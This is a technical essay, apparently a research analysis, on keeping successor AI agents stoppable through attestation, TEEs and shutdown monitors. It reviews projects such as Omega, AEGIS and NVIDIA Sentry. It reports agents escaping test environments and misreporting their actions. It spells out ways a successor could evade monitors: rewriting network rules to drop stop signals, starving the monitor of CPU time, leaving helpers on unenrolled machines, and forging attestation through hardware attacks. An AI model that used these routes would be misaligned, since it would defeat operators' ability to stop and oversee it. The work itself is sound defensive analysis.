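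The guardrails made many mistakes. Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Loki caught 81% of the false claims, but 29% of the claims it flagged were true. Jin and colleagues therefore say that developers should not advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. Because the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can also experiment until they find a way to evade it.

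### An unmeasured agent inside the same enclave

Jin and colleagues also warn that flaws in the wrapper could let the agent bypass the guardrail, for example by running arbitrary commands inside the enclave. The agent shares the enclave with the guardrail, but none of the three simulated attacks came from the agent, so the results don't show how hard a bypass would be.

A successful bypass of the guardrail could leave the evidence looking normal. The enclave contains a small attestation server that accepts text and returns a signed report that includes it. An agent that could run its own commands might send this server a response that had never passed through the guardrail. The report would still have a valid signature, a matching hash of the response, and the correct enclave measurement, since the measurement is taken at launch. Thomas and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their TPM,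 which could not easily identify the program requesting a signature.

The parts of this experiment correspond closely to those of the company's procedure:

| Proof-of-guardrail | The company's second server |
|---|---|
| Wrapper and guardrail, which the enclave measures | Kernel and shutdown monitor |
| Private agent, which loads later | Agent core |
| Developer, who might skip the guardrail | Agent that builds the successor |
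| User, who checks the report | Operators' verifier |

The agent core poses a harder problem than the private agent. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only prompts and other text that cannot run as code. The company can't do that with a core whose software the agent has rewritten, but it might do something similar with a successor that differs only in its weights. People would approve both the monitor and the program that runs the model, and the agent would supply only the weights, which are data. The model might still try to run commands through its tools, so the approved software would also have to confine those commands.

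A shutdown monitor's task is simpler than a guardrail's. It checks whether a stop signal carries a valid signature, without interpreting any text, so it should not have error rates like Llama Guard's. It can also run entirely on measured code. In the experiment, the Llama Guard model ran on an outside service, so the enclave's measurement covered the code that called the model but not the model's weights.

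However, a guardrail acts on every response, and users can check each one, while a monitor may do nothing visible for months. Jin and colleagues' results therefore provide little evidence about whether a monitor would still work when the operators needed it.

### Omega

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, designed a platform called Omega that keeps agents apart from the software supervising them. Many agents share one protected virtual machine, which Omega divides using the AMD privilege levels that Thomas and colleagues proposed for their kernel checker:

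- Level 0 holds a small program that controls which memory the other levels can reach and runs a virtual TPM. Bodea and colleagues call it the trusted monitor, but it does not receive stop signals.
- Level 1 holds the runtime and an orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their requests against a policy.
- Level 2 holds the agents and the language model. Agents have no direct access to the network or to storage, so they have to ask level 1.

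In this design, even an agent that could run any command at level 2 could not alter the orchestrator's memory. A shutdown monitor could run at level 1, where the runtime already has a command for deleting an agent's sandbox.

Omega also avoids measuring everything again each time an agent starts, using a method Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. At start-up, the hardware measures the level 0 program, which then checks the firmware and the level 1 kernel against reference values and stops the boot if they don't match. Each user then needs to attest the platform, including its GPU, only once.

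When someone first uses an application, Omega measures its code, model and policy and keeps the results in protected memory. After each request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these with the stored measurements. Averaged over 100 runs, attestation took the following times:

| Part | Time | When Omega measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 s | At start-up |
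| Model | 15.6 s | On first use |
| Agent | 1.6 s | On first use |
| Input and output | About 0.2 s | On every request |

These figures suggest how much time the company might need to attest each successor. Attesting everything takes about 25.7 seconds. The total falls to 17.4 seconds if the platform is already running and the agent supplies new code and weights, and to 1.8 seconds if only the code is new. Attesting the model would probably take longer for a large successor, because Bodea and colleagues ran their main tests with a model of eight billion parameters. Its weights take up a small fraction of the 100 gigabytes that, according to MITRE's draft, would take too long to hash at every start.

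Omega's launch procedure also resembles the rule that every successor must pass the same check. An application can start more agents only through the orchestrator, which fetches each one from a registry and validates it before launch. A new agent would run above the same supervising software as the old one, so its builder would not have to include a copy of that software.

Bodea and colleagues analysed the attestation with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. They assumed an attacker could read, change or drop any message on the network, and proved that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega platform with the required code, model and policy computed the result. The proof also assumes that the processor's and GPU's own attestation works and that the connection to the registry is secure.

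The attestation does not cover what happens to a component after Omega has measured it. Bodea and colleagues assume that a validated component keeps behaving as measured, and they do not defend against later compromise. An agent core that corrupted the kernel at 9:20 would violate that assumption.

The prototype also does not yet implement the privilege levels, the feature that matters most for a shutdown monitor, so Bodea and colleagues ran their tests without them and without the measured start-up. They timed a switch from one level to another and back at about 0.01 milliseconds, and estimated that the levels would add at most 0.03% to the time an agent takes. That slowdown is encouragingly small, but the estimate does not show whether the barrier would hold against an agent trying to cross it. The main attacks in their tests of Omega's policies worked by misleading the agent, for instance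 with a hidden instruction to email someone a file of passwords for online services. None of these attacks was an attempt to take over the orchestrator.

In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) present a prototype that runs the supervisor in an attested virtual machine separate from the agent's. They expect the overhead to have little effect on typical agent tasks.

### Checks without outside evidence

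In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated eight organisations whose agents send requests to agents at other organisations. Each organisation has agents for jobs such as admissions and financial aid. Before an agent acts, ATI compares its model, tools and system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) with approved versions. Other parts of ATI check the sender's identity and restrict what each agent can do with the databases.

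The test most relevant to successors replaced an agent's model with GPT-3.5-Turbo. ATI stopped the replacement in every trial when it used its comparison, but nothing stopped it in any trial without the comparison. Nguyen and Husain explain that the new model did its job, so its behaviour didn't reveal the replacement. A successor with no shutdown monitor could look just as normal. Across all 14 types of attack, the share of attacks that failed rose from 43% to 84% when Nguyen and Husain turned on all of ATI's protections.

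But these results depend on the checking software being trustworthy. In the simulation, all eight organisations run in a single process, where ATI makes its comparisons without signing anything. Checking an agent's model and tools took about 0.2 microseconds, which is long enough to compare short identifiers but not to hash a model's weights.

If the company used the same method on its second server, the agent core could replace ATI's code with a line that always reports a match. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their checks guarantee nothing against an adversary who controls the host computer.

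Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package for real use, in which the calling agent's host signs a report of what the agent is running and another organisation checks it. The signature protects the report in transit, but a compromised host can sign a false report. They suggest using TPMs or TEEs to close this gap but have not built such a version. They also did not use the package to produce the measured results.

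The simulation would have another weakness if an agent launched new agents. ATI checks only the first agent that receives a request, not agents that the request reaches later, so a successor that started halfway through a task could escape the comparison.

### Attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs

Hardware for part of the company's procedure is already on sale. NVIDIA runs an attestation service that checks the GPU and the main processor before a protected virtual machine receives any secrets. The agent does not control this service, so in that respect the service is a better verifier than a program on the company's own network.

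NVIDIA also measured how much its confidential mode slows down a large model. On its HGX B300 system, a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 produced 1.0% to 7.5% less text per second, depending on text length and the number of simultaneous requests. Most frontier developers could probably accept that slowdown. The company could therefore protect a large successor and keep most of the speed it asked the agent for.

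NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event" and says it adds no delay to requests once the model is running. A startup check suits customers who mainly want to keep a cloud provider from reading their data, but it is less suitable for a company that worries about later changes to the software inside the virtual machine.

Attestation is quick enough to repeat regularly. Omega takes 8.3 seconds to attest its platform. A server that stopped all other work for that long every ten minutes would lose about 1.4% of its capacity, and it could also keep working during the check. But repeating the same reports would not reveal a monitor altered in memory, so the company would still need software that inspects the running monitor.

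### A watchdog on a separate processor

In September 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, a product closer in purpose to a shutdown monitor. NVIDIA did so in response to reports from several leading AI developers that agents had broken out of test environments and reached systems they were not supposed to use. Some of the agents had also misreported what they did. The platform has two main parts. OpenShell is open-source software that runs agents in restricted environments. Sentry is a watchdog that runs on a BlueField-4, a processor that handles a server's network traffic separately from the main processor.

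Sentry can control the agent because of its position. In the reference design, the agent runs on the main processor, and the BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the AI model. NVIDIA (2026) says in a later description of the system that a component called DOCA Tower inspects traffic in both directions and applies the operators' rules. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. NVIDIA says this takes milliseconds.

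Another component, Argus, reads the server's memory from outside. According to NVIDIA's documentation, it lists new processes and reports hashes of running software without help from the server's operating system. Thomas and colleagues wanted a similar view for their kernel checker. The company could in principle use Argus to detect that a monitor on the main processor had disappeared or that its code had changed.

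Sentry has an advantage over a monitor in the disk image because the agent doesn't have to copy it to a successor. A new version of the agent that starts on the same server is behind the same BlueField-4, even if its builder didn't think about shutdown. NVIDIA also says Sentry's rules can depend on the hash of an agent's container. If the operators allowed only listed hashes, Sentry would block a successor until somebody added its hash to the list.

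The operators would then check whether the successor's server has a genuine Sentry with the right rules, instead of whether the successor's image contains the approved monitor. They can do this for a rack of machines they own by inspecting it. For a rented server, or a large fleet that an agent helps to manage, they would want a signed measurement of Sentry's code and rules that a remote verifier could check.

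It is unclear whether Sentry provides evidence about the watchdog's own software. A machine-written summary on NVIDIA's page mentions "attested telemetry" and tamper-evident records, which suggests that operators can confirm where Sentry's activity reports came from. Such reports would be useful after an incident, but they are not evidence about the watchdog's software. The separate processor makes it harder for the agent to tamper with Sentry, so the company would have less need to check it repeatedly. However, an agent with administrator access might still be able to install different rules.

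Sentry is also available only on supported hardware, whereas OpenShell can run on other companies' processors. A successor that moved to a server without a BlueField-4 would escape the watchdog. Cutting the path to the model would also do little to a successor that had a copy of its own weights and could run them on the main processor, although a large model would run slowly there. Gulf News' *Sentry can quarantine AI agents that cross security boundaries within milliseconds* describes the product as a safety net, not a universal off switch, which seems fair.

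### Locking weights to approved machines

The confidential computing company OPAQUE has published the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that resembles the part of the procedure in which the broker withholds the successor's weights. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, a model developer can send encrypted weights to a customer and state the conditions that the customer's machines must meet before a key broker lets them decrypt the weights.

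The operators could make an approved shutdown monitor one of the conditions. The evidence the broker checks already includes a measurement of the running workload, so the standard would not need a new kind of report. But the standard is designed to protect a model's builder from its customers, so it lets the builder set the conditions. In the company's case, the builder is the agent, so the company would have to give the builder's role to people, who would sign the conditions and hold the key.

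OPAQUE supplies 91 tests with the standard that anyone can run. All pass, but they use artificial evidence and made-up root certificates, and they skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. The public demonstration also runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. Help Net Security points out that passing the tests confirms the code's logic, and that confirming the hardware takes a separate test on the machine that will run the model.

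OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two commercial clouds. This is better evidence that the standard works on real equipment than the public tests are. But the broker can check only that a signature is valid, so it cannot detect whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip.

The tests check whether the broker responds correctly to a measurement, but they assume that a workload with the right measurement keeps its monitor running and that the monitor can stop the workload. For the company, these untested assumptions are a bigger concern than the tests' use of artificial evidence.

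### What a test with successors would add

In each of these projects, people wrote the safety component and decided where to put it. When the tests included tampering, people also chose the changes, such as altering one line of a guardrail. An agent asked to build a faster successor might make changes nobody would think to simulate. It might merge the monitor into a larger program, start it with different settings, or leave it intact but move the work to a process the monitor does not cover. Measured boot should catch the first two if the reference value covers the settings, but could miss the third.

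Nobody has tested more than one generation either. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the enclave accepts a new agent, but that agent does not build another. Omega's orchestrator launches many agents, but Bodea and colleagues measured only how quickly the agents start and communicate. They did not test whether each agent can create descendants only through the orchestrator, and the argument that operators can stop every generation depends on that restriction.

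It is also unknown how often the check would reject a good successor because of a harmless rebuild. In their attack tests, Jin and colleagues counted missed changes but not false alarms. If the verifier rejected one good successor in five, staff might start approving exceptions without looking closely, much like the "rubber stamps" Cao described.

A first experiment could use existing technology. Researchers could replace the guardrail in Jin and colleagues' wrapper with a simple shutdown monitor and ask an agent to build improved versions of itself on an isolated server. They could count how many versions had lost or altered the monitor, how many of those the verifier caught, and how many versions with an intact monitor it rejected. They could then send a stop signal to every version that passed and check whether it halted. In some runs, they could tell the agent to try to defeat the monitor,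 since an agent with no reason to look for a bypass may never find one.

Such an experiment could quickly reveal common failures, but showing that failures were rare would take much longer. If 100 admitted successors all stopped on command, the researchers could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 3%. To be equally confident that it was below 1 in 5,000, the rate that would keep the total risk to 1% over 50 generations, they would need about 15,000 stops without a failure. Automated testing might make that many trials practical for a small agent. The results would still cover only the agents, tasks and hardware tested, and a more capable successor might behave differently.

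## How an unmodified monitor can still fail to stop the system

The successor can keep working after the operators send the stop signal even if the company's hardware is sound, the attestation report is true, and nobody has altered the monitor in memory since start-up. The monitor relies on the software, wiring and settings around it, and people may have approved all of these without noticing a gap.

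### Paths the monitor cannot cut

Suppose the monitor stops the core by ending its processes on the server's main processor. The company later installs a network card with its own processor, and the successor moves some of its work onto the card for speed. When the stop signal arrives, the monitor ends the core's processes on the main processor, but the card keeps sending requests to other machines. The mediation premise no longer holds, because the core can act through a path the monitor doesn't control. Jin and colleagues address the same premise when they warn that an agent might bypass its guardrail by running commands inside the enclave.

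Some attestation reports leave out the software that controls such paths. According to *SoK* (2022), a survey of TEEs, the chain of measurements for an enclave usually covers only the enclave's trusted components, which typically exclude the operating system. If the company put its monitor in an enclave, the report could confirm that the monitor was unmodified without covering the software that decides which programs may use the network card. The company's procedure avoids this gap because it also measures the kernel.

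*Tyche* (2025) describes a small security monitor that isolates programs on a cloud server from each other. The hardware must give this monitor exclusive control over access to memory, processors, devices and interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its work and run particular code). This is a useful list of what to check for a shutdown monitor too. If a processor core could also change the access settings, it could restore any access the monitor had cut off.

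Resetting the whole server avoids the problem only if the reset reaches every part. Xu and colleagues require that a machine's other active devices reset whenever the main processor does, and that only such a reset can remove the storage protections. On one of their three test boards, ordinary software could reset the storage chip separately, which would have removed its write protection while the processor kept running. They fixed this by locking the protection with a secret number. A hash of the board's software would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in how the board's parts were connected.

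The best remedy is to cut the system off at a point that every path crosses, such as the server's power supply. A relay there stops the network card along with everything else in the server, so nobody has to list its components. The operators lose any unsaved work, and they need a separate plan for physical equipment, since a valve that the successor opened may stay open after the power goes off.

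### Stop signals that never arrive

The stop signal travels over the company's network to the second server, where the kernel passes it to the monitor. Suppose the successor has permission to manage the server's network settings and rewrites them to speed up its own traffic. The new rules discard any message of an unfamiliar type, including the stop signal. The monitor is unmodified and can still cut off the core, but it never receives the signal.

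The monitor checks the signature on each stop signal and rejects the signal if even one bit has changed, so an altered signal has the same effect as a missing one. The signature prevents forged stop signals, but it doesn't help genuine ones arrive.

*GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) explains that most roots of trust are passive, meaning they can prove that a device carried out a command but cannot make it do so, because malware may discard the command first. The paper presents an active root of trust for very small processors. When a chosen event occurs, such as the arrival of a network message, an interrupt starts trusted code. The hardware prevents other software from changing that code or turning off the interrupt. If anything disturbs the trusted code while it runs, the device resets and runs the trusted code before anything else.

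In one of three demonstrations, the trusted code read each incoming message and reset the device if the message began with the letter "r". A real device would also need to check a signature, which the demonstration omitted for simplicity. The design increased the processor's logic elements by 2.3% and its registers by 4.8%, and a computer took about three seconds to verify the hardware against seven formal requirements.

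This approach would protect the signal between the server's network port and the monitor. However, Aliaj and colleagues built it for single-core chips with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, so a server would probably need a separate chip to receive stop signals. It also wouldn't help if a message were lost before reaching the port.

The best defense against a lost message is a deadline, such as the company's expiring permissions and watchdog timer. Xu and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot block a device's messages indefinitely. They cite a 2015 finding that fewer than 1% of network-flooding attacks lasted more than a day. A successor that controls its own server's connection could block messages for much longer. But operators who only want to stop the successor can do without this assumption, which Xu and colleagues need mainly to get devices working again.

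A reset must also keep the successor stopped. CIDER lets a device collect a ticket in advance that allows it to start the same software once more without contacting the administrator's server. Suppose the timer has 60 minutes left when the operators decide to stop the successor, and goes back to 60 minutes after a reset. A successor with a ticket could then run for up to 120 minutes after the decision. Xu and colleagues suggest compensating with a shorter timer. The company could instead not use tickets, so that the core stays off after a reset until the operators approve a new start.

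### A monitor that gets no processor time

Even after the signal arrives, the monitor needs processor time to act on it. Suppose it shares one processor core with the agent, and the kernel gives each waiting task 10 milliseconds in turn. If the original agent had 50 busy tasks on that core and the successor has 6,000, the monitor's wait for its turn grows from half a second to a minute. The builder may have added the tasks only to do more work at once.

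The proof that a valid signal always stops the system depends on the monitor checking for signals repeatedly, but it sets no limit on the time between checks. The company needs a limit that holds for every core, including one that keeps the server as busy as it can.

Putting the monitor in an enclave would not guarantee that it can stop the system. *Sanctorum* (2018) describes a way to run enclaves in which the operating system cannot change an enclave's contents but can deny it service or destroy it, because the operating system still manages the machine's resources. The enclave's data remain secret and correct, which is enough for many uses, but a shutdown monitor also has to run.

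A timer can start GAROTA's trusted code at regular intervals, and other software cannot delay it or interrupt it before it finishes. Malware could still reset the device repeatedly, but the trusted code would run first after every reset. Repeated resets would be a poor way for a successor to avoid being stopped, because it would spend its time restarting.

On a server, operators could reserve a processor core for the monitor or run it on separate hardware, as NVIDIA does with Sentry. They could also connect the power relay to a circuit that cuts the power unless it receives a signed message from the monitor every few seconds. The system would then shut down if the monitor got no processor time, but a brief overload could also stop a successor that was working properly.

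### Copies and helpers on machines that send no report

Suppose the monitor halts the successor within two seconds of receiving the signal. A week earlier, the successor had started a helper on a test machine that an engineer had set up and forgotten, and the helper keeps working. The verifier never checked the helper because it received no report from that machine. A report covers only the machine that sent it, so even a perfect report from the second server cannot show what is running on machines that the company never enrolled.

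Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, explain that people can copy model weights and run many instances at once, and nobody can enforce a limit of one instance without tying it to hardware. Giving an AI goals that favour shutdown might not prevent the problem either. Conitzer warns that an AI whose main goal is to be shut down might first launch other powerful AI systems to make sure its own shutdown worked.

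An inventory of hardware would show which machines had not sent reports. Suppose the company owns 400 servers that could run a successor, and 388 have sent valid reports. Operators who look only at the reports see 388 successful checks and no failures. They need the inventory to know that 12 machines are unaccounted for, so that they can disconnect those machines or send someone to look at them. People should compile the list from purchase records and visits to the data centre, since a list that the agent maintained could leave out the same machines that are missing from the reports. Xu and colleagues' system needs a similar list, because the administrator's server can control only devices whose keys it stored during set-up.

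The inventory cannot include a server that the successor rented under another name. Controlling credentials helps because a copy on any machine needs a valid login to use the company's data or systems. Otsuka and colleagues describe systems that check a running process before giving it a short-lived certificate. Each copy of an agent can have its own certificate, even if thousands are running. The operators could cancel the certificates of a successor and all its known helpers, and refuse new ones to any machine outside the inventory.

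Many organisations could not do this today. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat AI agents as separate identities, and 45.6% run them on shared keys. If the successor and its forgotten helper share a key with other software, the operators can't easily tell which program sent a request, and cancelling the key interrupts everything that uses it.

Helpers may also start other helpers. Each time an agent passes on its authority, the recipient should get the same permissions or fewer, but according to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed standard exists for verifying this through a chain of several agents. The company could avoid needing one by forbidding the core to pass on credentials at all, so that every helper has to go through the admission procedure itself.

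Neither control would stop a copy that needed nothing from the company, which is another reason to give the agent only encrypted weights.

### Instructions written for an earlier system

The monitor was verified when the agent was a single process, against a specification that requires it to end that process after a valid signal and confirm that the process has stopped. The successor has one process that plans the work and 40 that carry it out. After a valid signal, the monitor ends the planning process, confirms that it has stopped and reports success, while the other 40 continue with the tasks they already have.

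Here the monitor does what people proved it would do, but the proof assumed that ending one process would stop the agent. The new core made that assumption false, and the old specification wrong, without changing anything the verifier compares.

Theoretical work on shutdown often leaves this detail aside. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a post about AI agents' incentives, says that shutting down presumably includes an AI's tools and "children", but treats this as unimportant to its argument. That is reasonable in a discussion of incentives, but anyone specifying a real monitor has to decide exactly what it must stop.

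Aliaj and colleagues leave it to the user to make sure the trusted code is correct. They expect the code to be short enough that bugs are unlikely, but short code can still be wrong for its surroundings. In another of their demonstrations, the hardware guarantees that an alarm will sound when a temperature sensor sends a signal. If somebody moved the device from an office to a freezer, the old temperature threshold would be useless, even though the code and the hardware guarantee had not changed.

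The specification also has to describe a safe final state. Xu and colleagues mention a traffic-control system that might switch to flashing red lights while its administrators deal with compromised software. If the company's successor AI were running a data centre's cooling, the monitor would need to switch the cooling to a simpler controller before stopping the core.

A specification will last longer if it defines the target by a boundary instead of listing its parts. "Cut power to everything in this server" covers the successor whether it runs as one process or 41. It does not cover a successor that spreads over several servers, so people should compare each new design with the specification before admitting it. They could also run a trial stop during every admission, like the one in the experiment suggested earlier, and check from outside that the successor's network traffic and computing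 have stopped. The trial would reveal the 40 remaining processes but could miss helpers that the successor starts only during later work.

### Checking how a program behaves

The hash comparison cannot reveal any of these failures because it identifies code without testing what the code does. Haldar, Chandra and Franz made this criticism of attestation in general in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004). They also pointed out that the number of approved versions grows quickly. If users can install any selection of 20 patches, a program has 2^20 (about a million) possible versions, even if installation order makes no difference.

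Haldar and colleagues proposed attesting a trusted runtime and letting it check other programs. A runtime, such as Java's, is software that executes portable code and controls what that code can do. They call it a virtual machine, but unlike the virtual machines described earlier, it does not imitate a whole computer. A remote party still checks the runtime and everything beneath it by hash. The remote party then sends the runtime a test to run on the program, and the runtime reports the result.

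Their first prototype applied this to a file-sharing network, in which dishonest programs can flood a victim with traffic by giving out false addresses. The runtime examined every outgoing message, checking that any address a program announced was the program's own and that any file it offered existed. Sending 5,000 messages and receiving the replies took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checks. A second prototype tested whether volunteers' computers were fast and accurate enough to help search for large prime numbers.

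This could help when the core is new in every generation, because the same test works on different programs. The company could have the runtime check that every outgoing message passes through a channel the monitor can cut. But the core would have to run entirely inside the runtime. Haldar and colleagues say their method does not suit native code, which runs directly on a processor and lacks the structure their analysis needs. Large models do most of their computing in native code on accelerators. The runtime could supervise the software that calls the model and uses its tools, but it could not determine what the weights would lead the model to do.

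Haldar and colleagues had no trusted hardware, so in their prototypes the operating system signed for the runtime. The prototypes show that checking simple rules can take little computation, but not that the runtime could contain a hostile program.

### Certificates for properties

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, also from 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble proposed a different way to separate behaviour from exact code. A verifier would check for a property, such as keeping programs separate from one another, and accept any system that had it. Sadeghi and Stüble worried that companies would otherwise use attestation to exclude competing software, such as Linux, and that a routine update would lock users out of data tied to the old version.

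A trusted third party evaluates a configuration S and signs a certificate stating that S has property P. The TPM signs a report that the machine started in configuration S. The verifier needs to know that both signatures are valid, that they refer to the same configuration, that P is the property it asked for, and that the report is fresh. The machine can prove all this cryptographically without revealing S. The company doesn't need that privacy, because it already knows what its server should be running.

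Certificates would make it easier to update the monitor. Sadeghi and Stüble suggest that a machine could transfer its keys to a new configuration certified to have the same properties as the old one. The company would need a new certificate for a recompiled monitor, but it could keep the same rule for deciding which machines receive keys.

The scheme is less helpful with a new core. Someone would have to evaluate each core before certifying that it stops on command, and Sadeghi and Stüble consider it difficult, if not impossible, to determine such properties automatically. They suggest that proof-carrying code might eventually do this for some properties. Certifying that the kernel, monitor and hardware together can cut off any core they run would be more practical, because one certificate would cover every generation that uses that configuration. But people already have to make that judgement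 before they approve the company's hashes, and a certificate would record it without making it more reliable.

### AEGIS

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe AEGIS, which watches an agent and compares each action with a list of permitted behaviour. They designed it for agents on supercomputers, where many users share storage and machines. They were concerned about agents that have valid permissions but follow malicious instructions hidden in data or tools.

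Each agent receives a signed profile based on its task. The profile limits the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, its running time and memory, and the data it may share with other agents. On each machine, a program attached to the Linux kernel records when the agent opens files, connects to the network or starts other programs, and sends a signed summary to a central verifier once a second. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and cancel its credentials.

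Li and colleagues tried four attacks, each three times, on a real server:

| How the attack worked | Data the agent sent out before detection (median) |
|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in a shared file | 68 bytes |
| Malicious instructions from another user's job on the same machine | 50 bytes |
| A compromised tool | 519 bytes |
| Two agents passing data between them | 503 bytes |

AEGIS detected every attack in about half a second, partly because the attacks began halfway between summaries that were one second apart. A violation just after a summary would go unnoticed for nearly a second. When summaries were ten seconds apart, detection took five seconds. The central verifier used less than 0.06% of the processor's time, but recording the agent's actions slowed programs that only opened or read files by 24% to 28%.

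In a separate set of simulated tests, removing any one of four specialised checks let one of the attacks through, and a profile that only restricted file locations caught none of the attacks. AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 legitimate actions, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the actions were independent and typical, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%.

AEGIS suits successors better than a method that depends on the core's code, because its profiles describe the task. The company could give a new core the same profile as the old one without knowing how the new one works. It could also add a profile that permits no actions after a stop signal. The 40 remaining processes would then violate their profile as soon as they opened a file or made a connection, and AEGIS could end them. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would not catch a process that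 kept computing without doing anything AEGIS records.

A profile can be wrong in the same way as a monitor's specification. Li and colleagues say that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and that an action the profile doesn't cover does not count as a violation. AEGIS can use a language model to write profiles from a task description, but Li and colleagues recommend that people review these profiles where safety matters most.

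AEGIS also depends on a trustworthy kernel, recording program and job scheduler (the software that starts and stops work on the cluster). The attackers in the tests could mislead an agent but did not have administrator access. A core that maintains the company's servers might have that access and could interfere with the recording program, so the company would still need to attest the kernel and AEGIS itself. Li and colleagues recommend AEGIS for sites that control how jobs are launched. A helper started without the scheduler on the forgotten test machine would have no profile, and AEGIS would not monitor it.

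## Attacks on the hardware, firmware and channel behind the evidence

AEGIS and the shutdown monitor both need a trustworthy kernel, and the operators' evidence about that kernel is a signed report. A valid signature proves that someone signed that exact report with a key the chip's manufacturer had endorsed. It doesn't show that the key is still secret, that the factory built the chip as designed, or that the measured machine is the one at the other end of the connection. If any of these is false, the verifier could find all the approved hashes in the report even though the successor has no monitor.

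Thomas and colleagues excluded hardware attacks from their claims. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers showed that attackers can steal keys cheaply and that several products could accept a report from the wrong machine.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

A processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it to the server's memory modules. In three studies from 2025, researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board that can observe or change the signals, between the processor and the memory.

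All three attacks exploited how current server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers this a major cause of two of the attacks. An observer who cannot read the data can still see when a value recurs, which may be enough to work out a secret key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

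| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | Physical | Physical | Physical, plus control of the kernel |
| What failed | Secrecy of Intel's SGX, including its attestation key | Protection of TEE memory against reading and, on SGX, changes | Secrecy of Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP |
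| Forged reports | Possible with the extracted key | Possible for SGX, because the attack can reach attestation keys | Demonstrated for SGX and TDX |

SGX protects individual programs, while TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes WireTap, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed and later extended into TEE.fail. A team from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM.

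TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for attestation. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They used it on a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, and extracted the key that Intel certifies for that individual machine. With that key they could sign any SGX or TDX report without running anything in a TEE.

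They also presented an NVIDIA GPU's attestation from another computer as if it came from their own. Patidar and colleagues prevent this by embedding the GPU report in the processor's quote, but an attacker who can forge the processor's signature on the quote can put any GPU report inside it.

Chuang and colleagues had a narrower result for AMD. They extracted signing keys that ordinary cryptographic software was using inside a protected virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. An attacker with one of the extracted keys could impersonate the virtual machine on a network, which matters for relay attacks.

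Neither Intel nor AMD treats these attacks as failures of its product. Intel says its protection does not cover physical interposers, and it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. It adds that an optional integrity check on its newer processors gives some protection against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the DDR5 attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Intel has also indicated that a software update cannot change how these processors encrypt memory, according to Chuang and colleagues, so the weakness will remain for the life of the hardware.

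Arguments that an attack needs rare equipment therefore deserve some suspicion. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), on a system for running AI on private messages, acknowledges that the links between the system's Hopper GPUs carry unencrypted data. To protect that data, Meta relies partly on the speed of the links and the lack of commercial equipment for intercepting them. These obstacles may well be real today, but people had said much the same about server memory.

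### Whether an agent could use a physical attack

TEE.fail requires control of the kernel and the installation of a circuit board. An agent that administers the company's servers might already control the kernel, but if it only runs software, it can't install the board itself. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes, so the agent would need brief help from a person or a robot.

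An agent that manages maintenance could order a modified memory module and send a technician an ordinary request to install it. The technician might not know what the work was for. KU Leuven says data-centre maintenance staff are among those who could carry out the Battering RAM attack, and that the attack leaves no trace. Nobody has reported an AI agent doing this, but an agent allowed to order parts and schedule repairs would have much of what it needs.

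If the AI controls purchasing, a server could also arrive already tampered with. Sakurai's defence against physical attacks excludes this case and makes the organisation responsible for its own suppliers. The company should have people choose the suppliers, inspect the machines on arrival and reset any stored attestation data before use.

An agent may be able to forge attestation reports without access to the company's servers, by obtaining a copy of a key that someone else extracted from their own machine. A verifier that accepts any genuine Intel processor would accept the forged reports, so its security depends on the least protected of those processors worldwide.

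For example, suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that somebody has extracted the key from any particular chip. If the verifier accepts 100,000 chips, the chance that at least one of their keys has leaked is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

If the verifier accepts only the company's own 400 servers, the chance that an accepted key has leaked falls to about 0.4%. The real leak rate is unknown, and keys may leak in batches, but accepting fewer servers greatly reduces the risk.

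### Accepting only known chips

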